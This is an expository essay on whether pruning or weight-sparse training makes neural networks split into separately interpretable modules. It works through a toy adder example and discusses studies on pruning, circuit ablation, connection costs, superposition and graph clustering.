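# Sparsity and modularity in neural networks: whether pruned circuits split into modules that can be studied separately

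## The hypothesis and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is modular to the degree that it divides into parts that do separate jobs and that a person can understand separately. Modularity matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute by examining their internal parts. A modern network holds millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and nearly every part connects to nearly every other. Yet engineers have known for decades that they can delete a large share of those connections and lose little accuracy. The hypothesis is that the network that remains might divide into groups of neurons small and separate enough to study one at a time.

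The hypothesis combines claims about wiring with claims about function. Evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the other, so we need terms that distinguish them.

### Neurons, weights and layers

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called the connection's weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common function keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. In the simplest networks, multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), neurons sit in layers and each layer feeds only the next. Training adjusts the weights and biases a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples.

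Consider an adder small enough to check by hand. It has four inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and its job is to add two pairs of numbers: the output $y_1$ should equal $x_1 + x_2$, and $y_2$ should equal $x_3 + x_4$. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, which makes twelve weights. Suppose training leaves six of them at 1, five so close to zero that they make no difference, and one stray weight of 0.2 running from the hidden neuron $h_2$ to the output $y_1$:

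$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_3 + x_4)$$

$$y_1 = h_1 + 0.2\,h_2 - 1, \qquad y_2 = h_2$$

The inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 9, mostly small, with an average of 2.5. This means $h_2$ averages 5, and the stray weight adds 1 to $y_1$ on average, which the bias of −1 cancels. So the adder is about right on typical inputs but wrong when $x_3 + x_4$ is far from 5.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Two kinds of component work on this stream: attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and MLP blocks, which are small layered networks running at each position. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel. Each component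 takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so it can affect any later component, however many layers lie between them. This makes it harder to find separate parts. A part can also be defined in more than one way. The five models in the study have between 234 and 1,188 components if one counts heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if one counts the individual neurons inside the blocks.

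### Pruning and recovery training

Pruning means setting some of a trained network's weights to zero. LeCun and colleagues' Optimal Brain Damage, an early framework for it, dates from 1989. The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights. If we cut the smaller half of the weights going into each neuron of the adder, we remove the five negligible ones and the stray 0.2. This leaves two groups with no connections between them, one for each sum.

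The cut also does damage, because without the stray weight the bias of −1 has nothing to cancel, and $y_1$ comes out 1 too low on every input. A little more training moves the bias to 0 and makes the adder exactly right. This is recovery training, and in practice it often runs alongside the pruning. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) trained small image classifiers until they had nearly stopped improving, then kept training while raising the share of zeroed weights to 90% on a schedule. The networks still classified about 98% of handwritten digits correctly. Repeating the process in rounds yields smaller working subnetworks than a single cut, according to *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020), a study of pruning in a language model.

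Magnitude pruning goes wrong when inputs differ greatly in size. Suppose $x_3$ and $x_4$ arrived in units a hundred times smaller, so that the numbers themselves were a hundred times larger and $h_2$ averaged 500. The stray weight would then carry 100 into $y_1$, against 5 from the weight of 1, and magnitude pruning would still remove the stray. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, built their method, Wanda, around this problem. It scores the weight from input $j$ to neuron $i$ as

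$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

the size of the weight times the overall size of the activations that reach it, measured on a small sample of text (128 sequences in their experiments). Within each neuron's incoming weights, the lowest scores go. Large language models need this correction because a few of their internal features run about 100 times larger than the rest. With half of the weights removed from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% under magnitude pruning and to 54.2% under Wanda. For the 65-billion version Wanda's loss was only 0.3 points.

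Wanda involves no recovery training, so the surviving weights keep their old values, and any structure among them was already present in the original network. Recovery training can build structure that the original lacked. Even in the adder it changed a bias, and in a large network it may change everything that survived pruning. A clean division in a retrained network is therefore weak evidence about the original. Pruning methods also try to preserve a network's outputs, including any flaws in them. In the rescaled adder, for example, Wanda would keep the stray weight and cut the useful one.

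### Three things called sparse

Researchers use the word "sparse" for at least three things. Two of these are weight-sparse networks, in which most weights are zero on every input. The first is a pruned network, which had all its weights during training and lost most of them afterwards. The second is a network trained under a limit on its number of nonzero weights. In the sparsest models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), roughly one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

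A sparse circuit is a small set of parts selected from a network because they matter for one behaviour, and the network itself may still be dense. For example, the original adder, with its stray weight, has a small circuit for $x_1 + x_2$ that runs only through $h_1$, but the adder's connections still form a single piece. Finding a small circuit in a dense model is therefore little evidence of whether the model splits into separate modules.

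### Circuits, ablation and learned masks

A circuit is a small set of nodes, with the connections between them, that is enough to produce one behaviour when the rest of the network is ablated. The nodes may be neurons, attention heads or whole blocks. Ablating a node means overwriting its activation with something uninformative to see what changes.

The best-known case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model with 144 attention heads, supplies the last word of a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands a drink to somebody. A simple procedure finds the answer, "Mary": list the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They isolated 26 heads that carry out most of this procedure. Their circuit experiments left every MLP block intact, so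 the results show that the 26 heads suffice for the behaviour when those blocks are in place. In a separate early test, knocking out all the MLP blocks except the first layer's left the model unable to do the task.

What to overwrite a node with turns out to matter. Take the adder again and ask whether $h_2$ is needed for $x_1 + x_2$.

- Zero ablation sets $h_2$ to 0. Then $y_1$ is 1 too low on every input, and $h_2$ looks necessary, although all it supplied was a constant.
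- Mean ablation sets $h_2$ to its average, 5. Then $y_1 = h_1$, which is exactly right, and $h_2$ looks irrelevant.
- Resample ablation gives $h_2$ the value it had on some other input, say 3 or 7. Then $y_1$ is off by 0.4 in one direction or the other.

Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation because, as the adder illustrates, later nodes may rely on a node's average activation as a hidden bias. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation forces more components into the circuit to keep performance up. Mean ablation can leave too few components in the circuit, because it preserves whatever is constant across the sentences used for the average. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the task's own sentences would have kept the fact that one name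 appears twice, which is half of the solution. Resampling, which swaps in a part's activation from another input, is a stricter test of whether variation in that activation matters. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* makes it the general test of an explanation, since swapping the activation of a part that does not matter should leave the behaviour unchanged. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces the average with a constant chosen by optimisation. The size of a circuit therefore depends partly on the ablation method as well as on the network.

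Searching for circuits by hand is slow, so researchers often train a mask to do it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, froze a trained network's weights and attached a trainable score $l_i$ to each weight $w_i$. The score fixes the probability $\sigma(l_i)$ of keeping that weight, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and every probability starts at 0.9. At each step the procedure draws an on-or-off switch $b_i$ for each weight, runs the network on a chosen subtask with $w_i b_i$ in place of $w_i$, and adjusts the scores to reduce

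$$L_{\text{subtask}} + \alpha \sum_i l_i .$$

Here $L_{\text{subtask}}$ is the error on the subtask and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty that pushes scores down. A weight tends to survive only if removing it would increase the subtask error. At the end, weights with a probability above 0.5 form the mask. The switches have to be all-or-nothing, because a mask that could scale weights up and down might change the function the network performs. Gao and colleagues place the switches on nodes instead, mean-ablate the nodes the mask turns off, and penalise the size of the circuit.

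A mask has so many switches to set that training it might assemble a solution the network never used. One check is to train masks on random networks, where there is no learned mechanism to find. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) did this for linguistic tasks, comparing masks with a small extra classifier trained on the model's activations. The masks were more accurate than the classifier on trained language models and less accurate on random ones. So masks do less of the learning themselves than that classifier does, but this doesn't show that every mask identifies a mechanism the network uses.

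### Modules and three grades of independence

A module can be defined by its connections or by its function. Filan and colleagues use only the weights. They treat the network as a graph in which neurons are the nodes and the absolute values of the weights are the strengths of the links. A module is then a set of neurons with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest, and the network's clusterability is how well the whole graph divides into such sets. Csordás and colleagues instead define a module as the set of weights responsible for a particular job. They point out that neurons can do little more than pass signals along. Two jobs may use the same neuron but different incoming weights, and grouping neurons by their connections will then miss the division.

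Under either definition, the useful property is independence, meaning that one can understand a part from its own contents and a small interface. Independence varies in degree, and it is strongest in the pruned adder, whose parts have no links between them.

The next grade is weak links, and the standard account of it comes from Simon (1962). *The Architecture of Complexity* describes a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, decently insulated walls between rooms, and flimsy partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If temperatures start out uneven everywhere, the cubicles within each room reach nearly the same temperature after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is nearly uniform. In a matrix of the heat flow rates between every pair of cubicles, grouped by room, the large entries sit in square blocks along the diagonal and every entry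 outside the blocks is below some small number $\varepsilon$. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the long-run changes. The mathematics comes from Ando and Simon (1961), *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, which used it to justify ignoring weak links in economics.

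Mean ablation relies on a similar approximation when it replaces a part by its average, but the proof concerns systems that evolve over time, with a fast time scale inside the parts and a slow one between them. A layered network that runs once per input has no such pair of scales, and its neurons are not linear. Paul Cilliers, a philosopher of complexity, argued more generally in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper that connections that cut across the hierarchy are non-linear, so one cannot count on their effects being small. For example, an alarm could be attached to the adder to go off when $y_1$ exceeds 10. With $x_1 + x_2 = 9$ and $x_3 + x_4 = 15$, the output is $9 + 3 - 1 = 11$, and the alarm sounds when it should not because of a link that is only a fifth as strong as its neighbour.

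A third grade allows strong links provided they are few and their meaning is known. Suppose $y_1$ had to add all four numbers, with a weight of 1 from $h_2$. The two halves would then interact strongly, but only one number would cross between them, and anyone studying $y_1$ could treat that number as "the sum of the other pair" without asking how $h_2$ computed it. Programmers do the same when they call a function without reading its code. In the model Gao and colleagues studied, the four components used to close a quotation mark have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough to inspect one by one. The circuit uses 9 of them, though the other 32 may still matter on different text.

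Independent parts take less work to check because the number of cases is the sum of the cases for each part, rather than the product. Each input of the adder takes ten values. If the two halves are disconnected, checking one takes 100 cases and checking both takes 200. If any input may affect any output, the check has to cover all 10,000 combinations. With five pairs of inputs, the figures are 500 and ten billion. Parts connected by an interface need an intermediate number of cases. The sum of two digits takes 19 values, so the version of $y_1$ that adds all four numbers needs 100 cases for $h_2$ and 1,900 for the part that receives its output, or 2,000 altogether. The number of cases grows with the width of the interface, so the interface has to be small. Simon concluded from this sort of arithmetic that complex systems not built from nearly separate parts may escape our understanding, so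 the ones we do understand are a biased sample. The fact that modular systems are common in nature and engineering is therefore weak evidence about what training produces.

### The hypothesis as five claims

Put in full, the hypothesis makes five claims about a network that has lost most of its weights:

1. Its weight graph splits into groups with strong links inside and weak links between.
2. The groups do separate jobs.
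3. Different behaviours of the network use separate circuits.
4. A circuit taken alone works the way it did in place.
5. All of this holds on data that nobody used to find the groups or circuits.

Any of these can be true while the next one is false, and variants of the adder are enough to show it.

If the two disconnected groups in the pruned adder receive the same pair of numbers, each computes the same sum, so the graph splits perfectly but there is no division of labour. Csordás and colleagues saw this gap between structure and function in earlier work that had clustered networks by their connections. It also applies to the later finding by Filan and colleagues that trained networks are often more clusterable than copies with shuffled weights.

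With the two different pairs restored, the network could have a final stage with two behaviours, reporting the total of all four numbers and reporting which pair has the larger sum. Each group has its own job, but both behaviours need both groups, so their circuits through the hidden layer are identical. Li and Subramani found something similar in language models, where circuits built from heads and MLP blocks overlapped heavily even between unrelated tasks.

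The original adder, with its stray weight, shows the difference between the next two claims, that circuits are distinct and that they are faithful. Its circuits are distinct, since one sum uses $h_1$ and the other uses $h_2$. When the $h_1$ circuit runs alone, with $h_2$ fixed at 5, it returns $x_1 + x_2$ without error, but the full network returns 2 too many when $x_3 + x_4$ is 15. The circuit would therefore get a perfect score for correct answers while failing to reproduce what the network does. Strict faithfulness means matching how the network works, including its mistakes. Wang and colleagues use the word for a looser standard, performing the task as well as the whole model. They also found a harder version of the problem in GPT-2 small, where some heads copy the name to the output only when the usual heads are ablated, so removing parts can change what the remaining parts do.

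Finally, suppose the test inputs for $x_1 + x_2$ all have $x_3 + x_4 = 5$. The circuit and the full network agree on all of them, so the circuit passes even the strict test, but the two disagree whenever $x_3 + x_4$ has a different value. Tests of real circuits can have a similar problem because they often use sentences or code snippets written to a template, which keeps most things constant. Gao and colleagues checked some of their nodes on the whole range of training text and found that only some kept a single meaning across it.

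A network may also divide its work cleanly even if its graph does not split into modules, because two tasks can use separate weights that connect to the same neurons.

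## Why fewer connections might or might not produce modules

The pruned adder came apart into two groups because its two sums had no inputs in common. The main reason to expect modules from pruning is a general version of that fact. Suppose every connection has a price $\lambda$, and the aim is to minimise

$$\text{error} + \lambda \times (\text{number of nonzero weights}).$$

If one output depends only on $x_1$ and $x_2$ and another only on $x_3$ and $x_4$, then a link between the parts that compute them, like the adder's stray weight, adds $\lambda$ to the penalty without improving accuracy. By this argument, the accurate network with the smallest penalty has two separate blocks, and any procedure that penalizes connections should push a network towards that structure.

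Penalizing connections can produce modules only if the penalty applies while the network can still adapt and if the outputs need different inputs. Simulated evolution can meet both conditions, and it provides the best evidence that this sometimes happens.

### Networks evolved under a connection cost

Neuroscientists have long suspected that pressure to limit wiring makes brains modular, since connections take material and energy and add delay. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested this idea on small simulated networks. Each network had eight inputs representing the pixels of a tiny retina, up to 14 hidden neurons in three layers, and one output. Certain patterns on the left four pixels counted as an object, as did certain patterns on the right four, and the network had to report whether both sides contained an object. Populations of 1,000 networks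 evolved for 25,000 generations, with 50 repeats of each condition. In one condition, selection favoured accuracy alone. In the other, it also favoured a smaller sum of the squared lengths of all connections, but this second criterion counted only a quarter of the time.

Their measure of modularity, $Q$, is the share of connections inside modules minus the share expected if the same number of connections were placed at random. An algorithm searches for the division into modules that maximizes $Q$. A network of two equal, unconnected halves has $Q = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ when each half is treated as a module.

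The median $Q$ was 0.42 with a connection cost and 0.18 without one. The left and right inputs fell into different modules in 56% of the trials with a cost and in none of the trials without one. In 39% of the trials with a cost, the network contained one neuron whose output always gave the correct answer to the left-hand question and another whose output did so for the right-hand question. No network evolved for accuracy alone had such a pair. The median network was also more accurate with the cost (100% correct) than without it (98%).

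Clune and colleagues also searched for the most accurate network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfectly accurate networks throughout the range, which helps to explain why selection for accuracy alone doesn't produce modules. The accurate networks were consistently modular only where the connection cost was low. In a follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that a connection cost also made networks hierarchical. Without one, networks did not become hierarchical even when the task was hierarchical.

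Two of the control experiments matter for pruning. One penalized networks for the number of their connections instead of the length, and the outcome was much the same. A result that depended on length would not carry over to artificial networks, whose connections have no physical length. The other control made mutations ten times more likely to delete a connection than to add one, with no penalty for connections in the selection. The networks ended up with no fewer connections and no more modularity, so frequent deletion was not enough without selection that favoured networks with fewer connections.

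However, a high $Q$ is weaker evidence of modularity than it seems, because sparse networks score higher by chance. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in gene regulatory networks*, Espinosa-Soto (2018) generated random networks of ten genes, which had an average $Q$ of 0.278 with 20 interactions and 0.135 with 50. The difference disappeared when each score was compared with those of random networks with the same number of interactions. From simulations of evolving gene networks, Espinosa-Soto concluded that sparseness alone was "neither sufficient nor necessary" for modularity, although it strengthened the effect of other causes.

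The networks that Clune and colleagues evolved under a connection cost had fewer connections, so sparseness itself probably accounts for part of the gap in $Q$ between 0.42 and 0.18. It would also explain why a connection cost raised $Q$ even on a task with no natural halves, in which the network had to detect whether any four pixels were on, though $Q$ was lower than on the original task. The figures of 56% and 39% are more convincing because they concern which inputs the parts receive and what the parts compute.

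It is also unclear how far this applies to networks that learn. Clune and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a preference for short connections made a learning network more modular, and a later study that did not reproduce the effect with other learning algorithms. The evolved networks were also penalized for connections from the first generation, whereas pruning usually begins after the network has settled on a solution. So the evidence supports training a network to be sparse more directly than it supports pruning one.

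### Goals that change but keep their parts

Changing goals may also explain modules, even without a penalty on connections. Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, evolved networks while switching the goal between tasks that combined the same subproblems in different ways. In the retina task, for example, the goal can alternate between detecting whether there is an object on both sides and whether there is one on either side. A network with one detector for each side only has to change the part that combines them, while an entangled network may have to change throughout. The networks became modular when the goal changed in this way, but not when it stayed fixed.

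The advantage in speed can be large. Clune and colleagues moved perfect networks from the "both" task to the "either" task and counted how many generations they took to become perfect again. The median was 3 generations for networks evolved under a connection cost, which were mostly modular, and 65 for those evolved without one.

But a modular circuit can need more components than a non-modular one, as Kashtan, Parter and colleagues (2009) found in *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*. They evolved circuits out of NAND gates, a basic logic component, and penalised each gate used. One goal was to report whether $x$ equals $y$ and $w$ equals $z$. The two comparisons share no inputs, so if such a penalty favours modules, each comparison should get its own block. With a fixed goal, evolution instead produced an entangled circuit of 11 gates, the fewest that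 can solve the problem. The modular circuit for this goal had 12. Modular circuits evolved when neighbouring populations faced different combinations of the same subgoals and some populations regularly died out, leaving territory for immigrants who could adapt quickly.

A NAND gate normally has two inputs, so a penalty per gate is close to a penalty per wire, and the result is a direct problem for the argument that penalizing connections produces modules. That argument shows that a link between two parts is wasted once each is doing its own job, but it doesn't rule out an entangled design that does both jobs with fewer parts. The accurate networks with the lowest penalty were modular on the retina task but not on the comparison task, and there seems to be no way to tell in advance which case a new task will resemble.

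Changing goals do not always produce modules either. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated gene networks whose targets alternated. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even in a version where only half of the target genes alternated.

This second reason is probably the weaker one for neural networks. A classifier trained on one set of images has one fixed goal. A language model comes closer to the conditions Kashtan and Alon set up, since different texts require the same operations in different combinations. But training minimizes the average error across all those texts, so it doesn't separately reward adapting quickly.

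### When sharing is cheaper than separating

The argument that penalizing connections produces modules also assumes that different outputs depend on different inputs. The conference abstract *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that mutations that multiply a connection's strength by a random number tend to make networks sparse, and that these sparse networks become modular when specific groups of inputs affect specific groups of outputs.

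In ordinary tasks, different outputs rarely depend on separate inputs. A digit classifier uses the same pixels to recognize all ten digits, and its outputs would have separate inputs only if each example in the dataset combined two separate images. When two outputs depend on the same inputs, they may well also depend on some of the same intermediate results, such as whether there is a closed loop in the upper half of the image.

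The arithmetic then turns against modules. As an illustration with invented numbers, let two outputs both need an intermediate result that takes 10 weights to compute, and let each output need 3 more weights of its own. A network that computes the result once and shares it uses

$$10 + 3 + 3 = 16$$

weights, and a network with a separate block for each output uses

$$2 \times (10 + 3) = 26.$$

A penalty on connections favours sharing, and the number of weights saved grows with the number of outputs. With $k$ outputs, sharing takes $10 + 3k$ weights and separation takes $13k$. For ten outputs, sharing takes 40 weights and separation takes 130.

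Sharing need not make a network harder to understand, provided the shared part passes on one number with a known meaning. But the network will not divide into one block per output, and the circuits for the two outputs will share 10 of their 13 weights. In a case like this, pressure towards sparsity makes different behaviours less likely to use separate circuits. Whether sparsity favours separate or shared circuits depends on how much the behaviours have in common, and the number of weights removed doesn't measure that.

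### Superposition

Neurons in trained networks often respond to several unrelated things, although the argument so far is based on each neuron having one job that a module could contain. One proposed cause of these mixed responses is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is anything the network represents, such as whether a word is a name.

Superposition works when features are seldom active together. Two neurons whose activations can be negative have room for three features if each feature sets the pair of activations to a different combination:

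$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

A later neuron reads a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's own two numbers, adding the products, and replacing a negative sum with zero. When only $f_1$ is active, the sum is 1 for $f_1$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ for each of the other two features. Those two readings become 0, so the network can tell the three features apart. When $f_1$ and $f_2$ are active together, the reading for each is only $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the network loses some accuracy by using two neurons instead of three.

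Now suppose $f_1$ is used for one task, and $f_2$ and $f_3$ for another. The tasks share no features, but the first neuron carries all three, so the two neurons cannot be divided in a way that separates the tasks. Giving each feature its own neuron would separate the tasks and take fewer weights: three to write the features and three to read them, instead of five and five. A penalty on weights therefore favours this arrangement as long as there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

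Pruning alone can't produce that arrangement, because it only deletes some of the weights that dense training has already tangled together. Training can reorganise the computation, and Gao and colleagues take this approach with their weight-sparse models.

With superposition, the number of nonzero weights also may not reflect the number of connections between features. A short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, distinguishes the two. Having few nonzero weights implies having few connections between features if the neurons and the channels of the residual stream are themselves the features, but in the two-neuron example they aren't. There, deleting the weight that reads the first neuron for $f_1$ makes that feature unreadable, while keeping it still leaves interference from $f_2$ and $f_3$ in the reading.

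One response is to look for the features first and the modules afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, which undoes some of the superposition. But the features it finds are not sparsely connected. According to *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, under standard training each feature is slightly sensitive to a long tail of earlier ones. These links can add up to a large effect even when each is negligible, a case that Simon's account of weak links leaves out. The paper proposes training for sparse connections directly, since they shouldn't be expected to arise on their own.

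### The residual stream as a common channel

Removing the connection between two neurons is harder in a transformer than in a simple layered network. In a layered network, a single weight directly links two neurons in neighbouring layers, and setting it to zero removes that link. In a transformer, MLP neurons in different blocks are connected through the residual stream, so there is no single weight to remove.

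Write $w_k$ for the list of weights with which neuron $k$ adds its activation $a_k$ to the channels of the stream, and $v_j$ for the list with which a later neuron $j$ reads from them. Leaving aside the rescaling that most transformers apply to the stream, the direct contribution of $k$ to the input of $j$ is

$$(v_j \cdot w_k)\, a_k = \Big(\sum_c v_{jc}\, w_{kc}\Big) a_k,$$

where $c$ runs over the channels. The two neurons are linked if there is even one channel that $k$ writes to and $j$ reads from, unless several such contributions happen to cancel.

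Deleting weights does not easily separate neurons that communicate through a shared stream. In a stream with 1,000 channels, pruning 97% of the weights would leave each neuron with 30 for writing and 30 for reading. If the remaining weights were in random places, an earlier neuron would still have about a 60% chance of writing to at least one channel that a given later neuron reads. With 99% pruned, leaving 10 of each, the chance would be about 10%, which in a model with thousands of neurons still links each one to hundreds of others. Real pruning does not leave weights in random places, so these numbers only illustrate how slowly the links disappear.

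The stream could still divide if, for example, one task used the first 500 channels and another used the rest. The parts attached to one set of channels would then have no direct links to the parts attached to the other. A penalty on weights might encourage this when the tasks have nothing in common, for the reason given at the start. But both tasks usually start from the same words and choose from the same list of possible next words, and the rescaling step depends on the size of the whole stream, so the two sets would remain somewhat connected.

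How modular a pruned transformer looks could also depend on how the graph is drawn. If each channel counts as a point, a busy channel becomes a hub that joins parts from every layer. If the channels are left out and neurons are linked directly, the graph has far more links than the model has weights. This choice does not arise for the simple image classifiers in the early experiments.

### What one pruned classifier looked like

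In 2020 a group of researchers tested a more basic hope, that sparser networks are easier to interpret, and posted the results online as an informal experiment. They had intuitions for and against it. Each zero weight means one less connection in a diagram of the computation, which should make the diagram easier to follow. But interpretation methods rely on different properties of a network, and some may gain nothing from sparsity.

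In one experiment, a classifier of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and 26,432 weights got more than 95% of test images right. It was then pruned by the lottery-ticket method, which removes weights, resets the remaining ones to their values from before training, and trains again. With 539 weights left, about 2% of the total, accuracy was 90.5%. The whole remaining network was drawn as a graph of additions, multiplications and non-linear steps.

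The researchers found it hard to learn anything from the graph, which had 963 points and 1,173 links. It became easier to read when they drew each first-layer neuron's weights as a small picture, with each weight at the position of its pixel. Some pictures showed recognisable shapes, and others looked like scattered dots. The later layers were still hard to read.

The researchers then pruned only the last two layers, leaving the first alone because its weights could be read as pictures however many there were. This network kept 95% of its weights and reached 93.5% accuracy. Its later layers were several times smaller than before, and the computation for each digit now fitted in one diagram. For example, the score for the digit 2 was a constant, so the network answered "2" when the scores for all the other digits were low enough. This network was easier to understand than the earlier one,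 even though it had nearly fifty times as many weights, and the researchers concluded that the number of remaining weights is probably not the best measure of interpretability.

Convolutional networks, which slide the same small filter across the whole image, did worse. One was pruned to 187 weights, with 80% accuracy, but the graph of its computation for a single digit still had 1,659 points because the network reuses each remaining weight at many positions.

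The experiment did not test whether the graph divides into groups, and one digit classifier could not settle the question for larger networks. A reader who studied the diagrams did notice a small example of sharing, in which two of the neurons that mainly ruled out a 9 also affected the scores for 0 and 4. The researchers had made the graph readable partly by drawing a separate diagram for each digit, which they acknowledged hides whatever the digits have in common.

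## Whether pruning splits the weight graph

Filan and colleagues tested the first of the five claims directly. They turned trained image classifiers into weight graphs, searched each graph for a good division into groups, and did the same for copies with scrambled weights. Pruned layered networks divided better than their scrambled copies, by 3% to 11% on the standard datasets, but small convolutional networks divided worse than their own scrambled copies. Even in the layered networks, roughly 70% of the weight was on connections between groups.

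### Measuring a division

The weight graph of a layered network includes the input pixels and the outputs as neurons. It excludes biases and any neuron with no remaining weights. In a convolutional network, each point is a channel, which is the output of one filter across the whole image. The strength of a link between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in the small filter that connects them.

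The score for a division into $k$ groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\text{weight of the links leaving } X_i}{\text{total weight of } X_i}.$$

A group's total weight is the sum, over its neurons, of the strengths of all their links, so a link inside the group counts twice, once at each end. Suppose a network has two groups, 2 units of weight cross between them, and each group has a total of 20. The cut is

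$$\frac{2}{20} + \frac{2}{20} = 0.2.$$

The n-cut divided by the number of groups, $k$, is the chance that a link leads out of its group if we pick a group at random and then pick one of its link ends at random, in proportion to link strength. Here that chance is 10%.

In the unpruned adder, with its negligible weights left out, each half has a total of 6.2 and only the stray weight of 0.2 crosses between them, so the cut is about 0.065. Pruning reduces the cut to zero. If we divide a network with no structure into twelve equal groups, eleven-twelfths of each group's weight leads to other groups, and the cut is 11. Filan and colleagues used twelve groups for their main results, and their layered networks started training with cuts between 10.2 and 10.4.

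### Finding the groups

A network with a thousand neurons has too many possible divisions to try them all, and no known fast algorithm always finds the one with the lowest cut. Spectral clustering, described in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007), is a fast approximation. It gives each neuron a position so that strongly linked neurons sit close together, then groups the neurons by position.

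1. Put the link strengths in a table $A$, and let $d_i$ be the total strength of neuron $i$'s links.
2. Look for a list of numbers $u$, one per neuron, that makes
$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}\,(u_i - u_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i u_i^2}$$
as small as possible. A strong link between two neurons with different numbers is expensive, so strong links pull numbers together. The best list gives every neuron the same number, which is useless for dividing them, so the search continues for further lists, each at right angles to the earlier ones (with neurons weighted by $d_i$). These lists are the eigenvectors of a matrix called the normalised Laplacian, $D^{-1}(D - A)$, where $D$ has the values $d_i$ on its diagonal. Standard software computes them quickly.
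3. Keep the first $k$ lists, so that each neuron has $k$ coordinates.
4. Run $k$-means on the coordinates. This places $k$ centres, assigns each neuron to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its neurons, and repeats until nothing changes.

For the unpruned adder with two groups, only the second list matters. Its values are 1.00 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, 0.94 for $h_1$, 0.68 for $y_1$, −0.89 for $h_2$, and −0.94 for $x_3$, $x_4$ and $y_2$. The gap between 0.68 and −0.89 separates the two sums. The stray weight moves $y_1$ some way towards the other half.

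The method can give a misleadingly low cut when a few neurons have no links to the rest of the network. Those neurons form a group that adds nothing to the cut, so the total can be close to zero even though most of the network is still in one piece. This sometimes happened when Filan and colleagues trained with a penalty on squared weights, and they retrained those networks until the cut was well above zero. That seems reasonable, but a low cut is informative only once someone has checked the sizes of the groups.

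### Random graphs are modular too

Sparse networks score higher on modularity by chance, as Espinosa-Soto found in random gene networks. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral had already studied the general case in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (2004), where they worked out how modular a graph looks when its links are placed at random.

One of their graphs has 200 points, with a 2% chance of a link between any two, which makes about 400 links. If we split the points into seven equal groups at random, each group contains about 8 links, but if we search for the best split, each contains about 36. That puts 63% of the links inside groups, against the 14% expected by chance, and gives a $Q$ of about 0.49. The networks that Clune and colleagues evolved under a connection cost had a median $Q$ of 0.42, though they were much smaller. The random graph scores this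 high because it can be divided in so many ways that some divisions are bound to have many links inside groups by chance, and the search finds one of them.

Sparseness makes this worse. For a random graph with $S$ points and an average of $c$ links per point, Guimerà and colleagues give the approximation

$$Q \approx \left(1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{S}}\right)\left(\frac{2}{c}\right)^{2/3},$$

which holds as long as the graph stays in one piece. Removing nine links in ten divides $c$ by 10 and multiplies the chance modularity by $10^{2/3}$, or about 4.6. They concluded that any claim of modularity has to be compared with a random graph.

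Pruning has a similar effect in layered networks, although the formula doesn't carry over exactly because a layered network isn't that kind of random graph and n-cut isn't $Q$. Filan and colleagues trained layered networks on images of pure noise with random labels. The networks learned nothing, and their accuracy was the 10% expected from chance, but pruning still lowered their average n-cut from 10.29 to 9.34.

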